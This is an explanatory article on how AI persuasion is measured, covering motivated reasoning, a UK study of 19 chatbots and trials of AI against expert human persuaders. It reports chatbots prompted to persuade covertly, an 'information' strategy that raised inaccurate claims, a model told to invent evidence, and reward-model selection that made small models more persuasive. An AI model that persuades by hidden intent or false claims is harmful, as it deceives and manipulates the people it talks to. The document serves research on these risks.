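# Evaluating AI Persuasion and Influence, Including on Audiences with Strong Group Commitments

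## What a persuasion test measures

A persuasion evaluation measures how far a message or conversation changes people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. Political scientists and psychologists have long tested newspaper articles, campaign advertisements and corrections of false claims this way. More recently, they have used the same methods to test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can write an argument in seconds and defend it for as long as someone replies. The persuader is the human or AI system that tries to change someone's mind, and the persuadee is the person it tries to persuade.

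Researchers disagree about how much these systems matter. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, name political campaigns and fraud as obvious uses. They also give reasons to expect little effect: advertisers and campaigners have long refined their methods of persuasion, a model may not improve on their best work, and messages from opposing sides may cancel out.

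Jones and Bergen use "influence" for any change one party causes in another's beliefs or behaviour. Persuasion is influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist, which rules out coercion. It can be rational, relying openly on reasons and evidence, or manipulative, covertly exploiting weak points in how people decide. Deception is manipulation through false beliefs. A chatbot that cites only true facts but omits every inconvenient one is hard to classify as rational or manipulative. When researchers instruct a model to change someone's mind, it will probably use a mixture of rational and manipulative persuasion, and the measured shift in opinion does not distinguish between them. For this reason, some company tests measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how far it succeeds in changing minds (efficacy).

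### The standard design

Most of the experiments follow the same plan. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used a typical version in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They recruited British adults through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each participant rated three statements about an assigned political issue on a scale from 0 to 100. A random draw then assigned participants either to a conversation with a chatbot instructed to argue for a set position or to a control group that had no such conversation. The conversations ran for two to ten turns. Immediately afterwards, the participants rated the same statements again.

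The persuasive effect is the average outcome among people exposed to persuasion minus the average in the control group. Measuring participants' views at the start is optional, but it makes the estimate more precise because researchers can adjust for those views. It also lets them look separately at people who began opposed.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair. If participants chose for themselves, those who picked the chatbot might be more curious or less sure of their opinions, and researchers couldn't separate the effects of those traits from the effect of the conversation. With enough people, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in every trait, including those no one measured. Many researchers also use an active control, which gives the comparison group a similar but non-persuasive experience, such as a chat with the same model about a neutral topic. This separates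 the effect of the persuasion from the effect of chatting with a model.

### A worked example

Suppose a city is debating a charge on cars that enter its centre. Researchers recruit 2,000 residents and ask how far they agree with the charge, from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). Half then chat with a model that argues for the charge, and the other half chat with the same model about gardening.

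| Average agreement (0–100) | Gardening chat (control) | Persuasive chat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Straight after | 48 | 55 | 7 |
| One month later | 49 | 52 | 3 |

Agreement rose by 10 points in the persuasion group and by 3 points among people who had talked about gardening. The 3-point rise may have come from news of a traffic jam that morning, or from people answering a question a little differently the second time. Whatever the cause, it presumably affected both groups, so looking only at the persuasion group would overstate the chatbot's effect. That effect is the difference between the groups' final levels of agreement, 55 − 48 = 7 points.

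An average rise of 7 points does not show how many people changed sides. Suppose that anyone above 50 counts as a supporter, and that all 1,000 people in the persuasion group end up exactly 7 points higher than they would have been otherwise. A resident who would have answered 20 now answers 27 and is still an opponent. Only people who would have answered between 44 and 50 become supporters. If there are 100 of them, support rises by 10 people in a hundred, and if there are none, it does not rise. The same average could also come from 100 people moving by 70 points while the other 900 stay put. Researchers use "percentage points" for both the average rise and the change in the share of supporters, so it is worth checking which one they mean.

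To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average. With a standard deviation of 28 points, the effect in the example is 7 ÷ 28 = 0.25 standard deviations. Coppock (2021), in a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, puts the usual effect of an opinion article or a video advertisement at about five percentage points, or 0.1 standard deviations. Those two figures are equivalent when opinion on a yes/no question splits evenly, because the standard deviation is then 50 points. On the city's scale, five points would be about 0.18 standard deviations.

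Chance can also affect the result. With 1,000 people in each group and a spread of 28 points, it could easily move the difference by 2.5 points either way, so researchers would report an effect of 7 with a 95% interval of roughly 4.5 to 9.5. The interval widens when they divide the sample by party or age group. It is wider again for the difference between one party's effect and another's, which is the 
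comparison behind many claims about committed audiences.

Durability is the share of the immediate effect that remains at a later follow-up. In this example, the effect fell from 7 points to 3 after a month, so durability is 3 ÷ 7, or about 43%. This calculation also needs the control group. After a month, the persuasion group is at 52, 7 points above where it started. Without a control group, 70% of the original 10-point rise would seem to have lasted, but 4 of those 7 points are drift that the control group shares. In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after a month. They counted only people who answered both times, so that a change in who replied could not be mistaken for a change of mind.

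### Beliefs, attitudes and what people do

The city's researchers measured an attitude, which is how far someone favours or opposes a thing. They could instead have asked about a belief, which can be correct or mistaken, such as whether the charge would cut traffic by a fifth. They could also have asked about an intention, such as whether someone planned to vote for the charge, or checked a behaviour, such as whether that person voted. Any of these can change without the others. A resident may come to believe that the charge would reduce traffic but still oppose it because of the cost, or may favour it but not vote. Most paid online studies measure only what people report on a screen, which limits what they can show about real campaigns.

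An earlier draft of *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2019) illustrates the point with an imagined Thanksgiving dinner. An uncle argues to a progressive relative that the United States should build a wall on the Mexican border. Coppock compares the relative's answers with those the same person would have given had the uncle missed the dinner. On a scale of 1 to 100, the argument lowers support for the wall from 2 to 1, raises support for spending on other border security from 20 to 25, and lowers liking for the uncle from 90 to 8. The relative is furious but has still moved towards the uncle's view on spending.

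This is why ratings of how persuasive a text seems are a weak substitute for measured change. People tend to rate arguments highly when they already accept them. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, asked students to set their feelings aside and rate the strength of arguments for and against gun control or affirmative action. Students who had strong views or knew a lot about politics still tended to rate their own side's arguments as stronger. Readers who already agreed with a text could therefore rate it much higher than readers whose views it moved by 7 points.

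Asking people whether they have changed their minds is not much better. A much-cited 1979 study by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper used self-reports of changed attitudes to the death penalty to argue that mixed evidence moves people on opposing sides further apart. Taber and Lodge agree with the conclusion but find the evidence for it unconvincing, because nobody compared people's attitudes before and after they saw the mixed evidence.

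### What "resistance" can mean

A group commitment is an attachment to a party, nation, faith or other group that bears on what a person believes or is willing to say. Suppose half the residents in each arm of the city experiment support the Harbour party, which proposed the charge, and half support the Hill party, which opposes it. After the chats, Harbour supporters average 70 in the control group and 77 in the persuasion group, while Hill supporters average 26 and 33.

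Hill supporters moved 7 points, as far as Harbour supporters did. But they still reject the charge and are still 44 points below Harbour supporters, so a journalist who interviewed them afterwards might well conclude that the chatbot had failed to persuade them. To learn whether a group has moved, researchers have to compare it with its own control group, not with the other party or the midpoint of the scale.

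Resistance could take four forms. The simplest is a smaller shift. Hill supporters would end at 29 instead of 33, an effect of 3 points compared with Harbour's 7. A stronger form is backfire, movement away from the position a message argues for. Hill supporters who talked to the chatbot would then finish below their control group's 26, at 22 for example.

Resistance can also appear as faster decay. Supporters of both parties move by 7 points at first, but a month later the effect is 5 points among Harbour supporters and 1 point among Hill supporters, for durabilities of 71% and 14%. Researchers who measured only the initial effect would report that the two groups responded identically.

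Finally, people can refuse to listen. If only one Hill supporter in five would hear the argument out in ordinary life, a 7-point effect among the listeners comes to 1.4 points across all Hill supporters. Taber and Lodge saw something similar when they let students choose what to read. The students could open eight of sixteen hidden arguments, each labelled with its source. Politically knowledgeable students chose their own side for 70–75% of the arguments they opened. Knowledgeable opponents of stricter gun control, for instance, opened on average six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the opposition.

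The standard design can barely detect this last form of resistance, because researchers pay everyone to sit through the message. Refusal shows up only when people quit partway, and if more people quit one group than the other, the comparison is no longer fair. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after random assignment, with some signs that the losses differed between conditions. When they reran the analysis assuming that everyone who left had not changed their mind, the main results held.

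People can also seem resistant to persuasion because they have little room left to move on the scale. A Harbour enthusiast who starts at 96 can rise by 4 points at most, however good the argument. Coppock gives a real example from polls on President George W. Bush after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Approval among Democrats rose from 30% to 81%, a gain of 51 points out of a possible 70. Approval among Republicans rose only from 88% to about 98%, but that was about 10 of the 12 points available.

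Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues with middling support for their first set of conversations to avoid this problem. Across all their experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points on the scale, and among people who began by disagreeing it was 15.2. Those people also had more room to move up the scale, so the larger effect doesn't necessarily mean that opponents are especially open-minded.

### Two expectations about committed audiences

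Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether it suits a desired conclusion. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer and tend to think harder and more carefully. People with a directional goal want a particular answer, and they search their memories for facts and rules that support it without noticing how selective the search is. But they also want a justification that would satisfy a neutral observer, so they believe what they wish "only to the extent that reason permits" and often have to accept conclusions they dislike. If this account is right, a committed audience should be harder to persuade than others, but a strong argument should still persuade it to some extent.

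Taber and Lodge theorize that feelings about a politician or a policy come to mind before any considered thought and then steer it. In their account, people accept arguments they agree with at face value, look for flaws in those they oppose, and prefer sources that share their views. They end up with more support for what they already thought, so even a balanced set of arguments should make their views more extreme. After rating arguments about affirmative action, the most politically knowledgeable students held views that were on average 27% more extreme than before.

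The worked example helps show the limits of this evidence. Each group behind the polarisation results contained only about 40 students, and no control group answered the questions twice without seeing arguments in between. The students also saw arguments for both sides, so their polarisation is not backfire in the strict sense, which concerns one-sided messages.

A third version starts from social standing. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, argues that an ordinary person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate or on policy, so a mistaken opinion does that person no harm, while one that friends and colleagues reject can do a great deal. It is then rational for each individual to fit the evidence to the group's position, but disastrous when everybody does it. Skilled reasoners should be better at fitting the evidence in this way, and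 Kahan cites an experiment in which highly numerate people read data on gun control more accurately than others, but only when the data favoured their own side. Kahan (2017), in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, concludes that supplying correct information is not enough, and that someone must also keep factual questions from becoming signs of group membership.

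Kahan requires a test of this idea to keep the evidence the same and change only what it seems to imply about the participant's group. In one such experiment, people judged whether a short reasoning test was a good measure of open-mindedness. They thought better of the test when told that people who shared their group's position on climate change had scored higher on it.

The rival expectation is parallel updating, in which people on opposite sides move in the same direction, by similar amounts, after receiving the same information. Coppock distinguishes a strong form of the claim, that the effect is identical for everyone, from a weak form, that backfire does not occur. Coppock concedes that the strong form is easy to refute, because a large enough experiment will nearly always show some difference between groups, but regards most such differences as politically trivial.

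Coppock's own opening example does not fit "similar amounts" very well. Coppock and two co-authors gave people a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax, then asked them to rate the tax from 1 to 7. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Both parties moved towards the senator's position, so there was no backfire. Ten days later, 80% of the effect remained among Republicans and 58% among Democrats, which made the Republican effect about three times the Democratic one.

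The two camps also measure different things. Much of the evidence for motivated reasoning concerns how people judge an argument or a piece of evidence, whereas Coppock looks at where they stand afterwards. Coppock uses a small calculation to show that someone can dismiss a report and still move towards it. Imagine a sceptic who puts the probability of climate change at 1%. The sceptic thinks that scientists write whatever they like, and would expect a report of warming with probability 0.99 if climate change were real and 0.98 if it were not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

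(0.99 × 0.01) ÷ (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0101.

The sceptic's probability has moved 0.01 percentage points in the direction the report supports. That fits the weak form of parallel updating, but so small a change would hardly satisfy the report's author.

Coppock's claim of parallel updating covers facts and arguments but not group cues, which are messages about who supports what. Coppock accepts that hearing that Republicans back a bill usually raises support among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats, and that real messages often mix cues with arguments. This limit matters for committed audiences because it leaves open how a persuadee responds to an out-group source, meaning a persuader that seems to belong to, or to favour, a group the persuadee opposes.

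The evidence for backfire has weakened considerably. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that conservatives who read a correction stating that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. The finding became famous, but later researchers mostly failed to reproduce it. In an early draft described by Poynter (2016), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter found backfire on one of 36 issues, the Iraq weapons claim. In the finished paper, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2017), they reported five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, and found no correction that triggered backfire.

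Ideology still made some difference. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), moderates showed a statistically detectable response to corrections on 96% of issues, liberals on 85% and conservatives on 83%. These figures don't measure how far each group moved, so they don't show whether committed people moved less.

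## What makes a chatbot persuasive: the UK study of 19 models

Chatbots that concentrated on facts persuaded people most in the British experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. The experiments also tested appeals to people's values or their group, which should work better than facts if people judge evidence by whether it suits their side. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, carried out the work with researchers at Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. The chatbots that concentrated on facts also made more false claims, and it is still uncertain how much of their success came from the facts themselves.

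The three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and covered 19 models and 707 political issues. 42,357 different people took part; the total of 76,977 participants counts each person once for every experiment they joined. All the models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so their scores may not hold for current systems.

### How the experiments worked

The researchers followed the standard plan, with conversations of two to ten turns. Participants gave three ratings from 0 to 100, for how far they supported a policy, whether they thought it was a bad idea, and whether they expected it to have good consequences. One policy was that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Most people in the control groups chatted with a model about harmless topics such as cats or office work. The researchers call the set of issues politically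 balanced, although they classified 49% of the positions in the larger set as leaning towards Labour and 31% towards the Conservatives.

The researchers told each model to win the participant over to an assigned position, or to strengthen the agreement of anyone who already held it, without revealing that it was trying to persuade. Participants knew they might talk to an AI, and the researchers explained the persuasive purpose in a debriefing afterwards. Participants could collect their full fee after two turns, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

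A random draw also decided which model each participant talked to, which persuasion strategy the model used, whether it had extra training in persuasion, and whether it received personal information about the participant. This makes it possible to measure how much each one affects persuasion.

### Conversation against a written message

In two of the experiments, some participants read a single 200-word argument instead of having a conversation. A message from OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved it by 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.60. Hackenburg and colleagues report these gains as 41% and 52%, although 2.94 is closer to 48% of 6.1. People in conversations also read more, about eight messages from the model on average, so part of the gain may have come from the extra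 material rather than the exchange.

A month later, conversation's advantage over the written message had almost disappeared. Conversations with GPT-4o kept 36% to 42% of their effect, while the message kept about half. In the part of the study that tested both, the effect of conversation fell from 8.80 points to 3.17 (95% interval 2.1 to 4.2), and the effect of the message fell from 6.05 to 3.00 (1.5 to 4.5). These estimates are imprecise, so conversation may still have been somewhat better, but a campaigner who cares about opinion a month from now has little reason to prefer a nine-minute chat to a short text.

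### Larger models and newer releases

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a large collection of writing, and the computation this takes is a common measure of the model's scale. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model so it can hold a conversation and follow instructions.

To isolate the effect of scale, Hackenburg and colleagues gave ten openly available models the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. The smallest, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), moved opinion by 1.2 points, and the largest, with 405 billion, moved it by 8.7. Among these models, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with an extra 1.83 points of persuasion, compared with 1.59 across all the models in the study.

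The pattern was much weaker among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, with an estimated gain of 0.32 points for a tenfold increase in computation and an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. xAI's Grok-3 took an estimated twelve times as much computation as GPT-4o, but it moved opinion by 9.05 points, compared with 11.76 for the March 2025 release of GPT-4o and 8.62 for the August 2024 release.

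Across all conditions in the third experiment, the newer GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the older one, a larger gain than the 3.19 points the fitted trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. The researchers attribute the difference to post-training because they assume the two releases are the same size. The inference is reasonable, but OpenAI has not published its methods, so outsiders can't tell which change mattered or whether OpenAI intended it.

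### Training a model to persuade

The researchers also tried two ways of making models more persuasive. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good examples. They trained the open models on about 9,000 conversations from the first experiment in which participants had moved further than their starting views and backgrounds would predict. This added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

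The second method used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, for which they knew how far each participant's opinion had moved.
2. They cut each conversation off after every turn and trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from the part it had seen, how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. The copy also learned to predict other things, such as the participant's next reply, which helped to prevent it from merely memorising the examples.
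3. In later experiments, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies after each message from a participant. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

Here the reward model only chose among the chatbot's replies and did not change the chatbot itself. Developers often use reward models during training instead, adjusting a chatbot until it writes high-scoring replies on its own.

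This added 2.32 points for the open models, which averaged 7.3 without it. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model small enough to run on a laptop, gained the most. Its effect rose from 5.9 points to 9.0, an increase of 51%, which put it level with or slightly ahead of the August 2024 GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on commercial models. The experiment only partly supports this, because a specially trained GPT-4o chose among the small model's replies at every turn, so the system still depended on a large commercial model.

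For the commercial models, the reward model added only 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest this was because these models' candidate replies were more alike, leaving the reward model less to choose from. They also think a reward model could do better than theirs, which compared only replies written under the same strategy.

### Personal information

Political campaigns have long hoped to gain by tailoring each message to its reader. In the first experiment, half of the chatbots received the participant's starting score and written reasons for it. In later experiments, the researchers also used age, gender, education, party, ideology and other details when training models and choosing replies.

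Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points without it. No method added as much as a full point. However, every chatbot, including the "generic" ones, could respond to what a participant wrote during the conversation, such as an objection explained in the second turn. The comparison therefore measures only the benefit of having information beforehand.

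### Eight ways to argue

The choice of strategy made more difference. The researchers wrote eight prompts, which are instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. One prompt only asked the model to be as persuasive as it could, and the table compares the other seven with it. "Claims" are statements that someone could fact-check.

| Strategy | What the model had to do | Gain over basic prompt, all experiments (points) | Gain, third experiment (points) | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
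|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present new facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mixture | Switch freely among the other strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that similar or respected people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell moving stories about individuals | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
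| Moral reframing | Connect the policy to the person's moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask questions and listen before arguing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Overall, the information prompt moved opinion by 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt, which moved it by 8.34. The norms prompt, which came closest to an appeal to group membership, was no more persuasive than the basic prompt.

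These results don't show that stories or careful listening are poor ways for humans to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may see an AI as less empathic, which would particularly weaken these strategies. In deep canvassing, a model that uses its first few turns to ask about someone's views also has fewer left to make its own case, and these conversations had ten turns at most. The storytelling prompt asked the model to describe someone it had recently spoken to online, so the model had to invent a person.

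### Counting the claims

The most persuasive strategy also produced the most claims. To see whether this pattern held more widely, the researchers measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, true or false. They gave each of the models' messages to GPT-4o and asked it to list every checkable claim, leaving out anything obvious. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. The researchers treated claims scoring above 50 as accurate.

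They tested this method on 198 messages that two professional fact-checkers also assessed. The automated claim counts correlated with the average of the two human counts at 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and the accuracy scores correlated at 0.84. The two fact-checkers' accuracy scores correlated with each other at only 0.67, which suggests that these claims are hard to judge. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 GPT-4o, so the test didn't cover the models that made the most claims and the most errors.

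Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The researchers estimate that claim density explains 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and 75% among commercial models. Claim density seems to have increased since then. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment that used the same persuasion prompt and 60 of the same positions with a newer model, which made 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in the UK study.

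### Do the facts do the persuading?

Random assignment shows that the information prompt made the models more persuasive and led them to make more claims, but not that the claims caused the persuasion. The prompt also asked for a logical case, helpful analogies, answers to misconceptions and an authoritative manner, any of which could have changed minds. The study did not randomly vary the number of claims while keeping everything else the same.

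Some results don't fit the claim-density account well. In the third experiment, the norms prompt produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was slightly less persuasive. Evidence that other people support a policy may be less persuasive than evidence that the policy works, even though both count as claims. In the first set of conversations, the debate prompt was about half a point more persuasive than the information prompt, although it produced fewer claims (5.7 compared with 8.9).

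Extra claims explain little of the reward model's effect, since it raised the open models' output by only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for 0.35 of the 2.32 points it added, or about 15%. It must mostly have been selecting for something else, perhaps more relevant facts or better answers to objections. For the information prompt in the third experiment, the same calculation overestimates the gain. That prompt produced 17.5 more claims than the basic prompt, which should have added about 5.2 points, but the actual gain was 2.81. The figure of 0.30 is therefore a rough average, and adding claims will not reliably produce that much extra persuasion.

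The researchers also measured information by asking participants how much they agreed that they had learned a lot. Strategies that scored higher on this question were again more persuasive, which makes it less likely that the result depends on how GPT-4o counts claims. But people who have just changed their minds may be more inclined to report that they learned something.

Experiments that restrict information directly provide better evidence. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (Argyle, 2025), a commentary in *Science*, describes a separate study in which Hause Lin and colleagues told a chatbot not to use factual claims and found that it became substantially less persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a chatbot became 4.2 points less persuasive when limited to human writing speed and message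 length. However, shortening messages can also reduce the number of claims. In an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that a concise version of a chatbot wrote 52% fewer words but made only about a third fewer claims. A test that shortens messages will therefore struggle to separate the effect of facts from the effect of length.

Information probably causes some of the persuasion. The UK study doesn't establish how much, and the reward model's results suggest that the choice of what to say matters as well as the number of facts.

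### The cost in accuracy

Most of the claims were accurate. Averaged over all the models, 81% of claims scored above 50. But the information prompt made every model in the third experiment less accurate as well as more persuasive. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for the other seven prompts together, then for the information prompt.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect (points) |
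|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

The reward model also reduced accuracy, but by less, lowering the share of accurate claims from open models by 2.2 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points but had little effect on persuasion. Larger or newer models did not always make fewer errors. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5 got about 30% of its claims wrong, 13 percentage points more than GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older.

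AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* offers one possible explanation, that a model making more and more claims eventually runs out of facts it knows well and turns to weaker material. The prompt may also have contributed. It asked for new information that the participant was unlikely to know, and obscure facts are easier to get wrong. It also did not ask the model to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, write that the models in the UK study and in Lin's were told to remain factual, but the published UK prompts contain no such instruction.

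It would be more worrying if false claims themselves caused the success. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model, Llama-3.1-405B, that it could make up evidence whenever a falsehood would persuade better than the truth. Its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. But the instruction reduced the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well false claims persuade.

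The researchers also compared all their conditions statistically, and in the third experiment each additional accurate claim was associated with about 0.31 points more persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with almost none. Argyle concludes from the two studies that false information persuaded people just as well as true information. The UK figures don't support that conclusion very well, but they can't rule it out because they compare whole conditions, and a condition with many false claims may be less persuasive for other reasons. For example, Grok-3 made the most claims of any model in the table and got more than half of them wrong under the information prompt. It was less persuasive than GPT-4.5, but the two models differ in much besides accuracy.

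### Combining the levers

Finally, the researchers estimated how persuasive a chatbot could be if someone combined the best model, strategy, training and personal information. They used a statistical model to predict which combinations would be most persuasive, picked the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, and measured how far those participants' views had moved. The average effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who were initially opposed, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. The chatbots in these 500 conversations made an average of 22.5 claims each, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations.

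For comparison, Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. That figure measures votes, though, and a large shift on the study's opinion scale may not change anyone's vote. On this evidence, Argyle describes AI as "a very good, but likely not superhuman, persuader" on the average political issue, and notes that party loyalties and votes are usually harder to shift than opinions about a specific, less prominent policy. AISI also cautions that the strongest effects came from long, information-filled conversations, and that it is unclear how many people would choose to have one outside a survey.

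## AI against trained human persuaders

In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, AI models changed people's minds more than ordinary paid participants, tournament winners, champion debaters and professional fundraisers did. The experiments included 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported the results in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026, revised November 2026). Several of them had also worked on the UK study of 19 models.

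In the first three experiments, each persuadee gave a rating from 0 to 100 to one of ten British policy proposals, such as keeping the monarchy, allowing more immigrants or raising the state pension age. They then talked with a randomly assigned partner, which was either a human persuader, an AI persuader or a model that chatted about a neutral topic. Nobody told the persuadees whether their partner was human. A typical persuasive conversation took six turns and 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and they used the information prompt that had worked best in the earlier study.

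### The human competitors

The weakest human persuaders were 132 Prolific workers chosen without regard to skill. They earned £12 an hour, plus a £10 bonus if they finished in the top tenth. To find better persuaders in the same pool, the researchers held a four-round tournament over three weeks. In it, 1,154 people competed in 9,475 conversations, and 87 of the best then competed against AI.

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policy positions to argue, and the other human persuaders had to argue the same ones. The researchers paid the debaters for about eight hours of preparation. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They had a week's notice of the issues.

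The top four performers in each of these three skilled groups won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned an average of about £8 per conversation, with higher pay the more effective they were relative to AI.

| Human persuaders | Number | Base pay per hour | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
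| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The debaters moved opinion nearly twice as far as the random laypeople, so skill clearly mattered. But even the best human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. The estimation method pulls extreme individual scores towards the group average, because most people held too few conversations to be scored precisely. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 individual scores were above AI's by a statistically detectable margin, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance alone.

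The chat interface put the humans at some disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, which also stopped debaters from pasting in prepared answers. Humans also couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have slowed people down. They also acknowledge that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom an audience already knows and trusts. A local councillor or a priest might do better than a champion debater, but nobody in these experiments had that kind of standing.

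### Opponents, and what remained ten months later

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. Some of these people would have switched to supporting the proposal anyway, but that should be about equally true of every group, so it can't explain the gap between AI and humans.

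The researchers also divided persuadees in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological traits, into 49 subgroups. AI had a statistically detectable lead in 46 of them in the June version of the paper and in 45 after the revision. In the June version, its lead was larger among people who started with less favourable views, at 8.7 points for those at the 25th percentile of starting attitudes and 3.7 points for those at the 75th. As before, people lower on the scale had more room to move.

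These results make it hard to argue that opponents ignore a well-argued case. They are weaker evidence on whether committed people resist persuasion more than others, because AI could outperform human persuaders by five points whether a group's views shifted a lot or very little. The persuaders were also anonymous, so their audience had no party or organisation to distrust.

In September 2026, the researchers invited all participants to answer again. In the first two experiments, after a median of ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had faded too. Any remaining lead AI had over the debaters could hardly have exceeded two points, unless the debaters' effect had reversed. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but the decline fits the earlier UK study, in which GPT-4o's effect shrank by more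 than half in a month.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The second experiment tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI by changing the conditions for both. The researchers built a coaching tool for the humans, and 43 of the debaters returned to use it for two four-hour sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their past conversations had moved the persuadee, and what the AI would have written at any point.

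After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be due to chance.

The other approach limited AI's throughput, the rate at which it produces text. In the first experiment, debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers therefore made some of the models wait about 92 seconds before each reply and aim for an average of 51 words.

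The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed word limits only loosely. To correct for this, the researchers set a new target each day:

target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose the debaters average 51 words, and a model has averaged 60 words with 40% of the conversations done. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring its final average down to 51.

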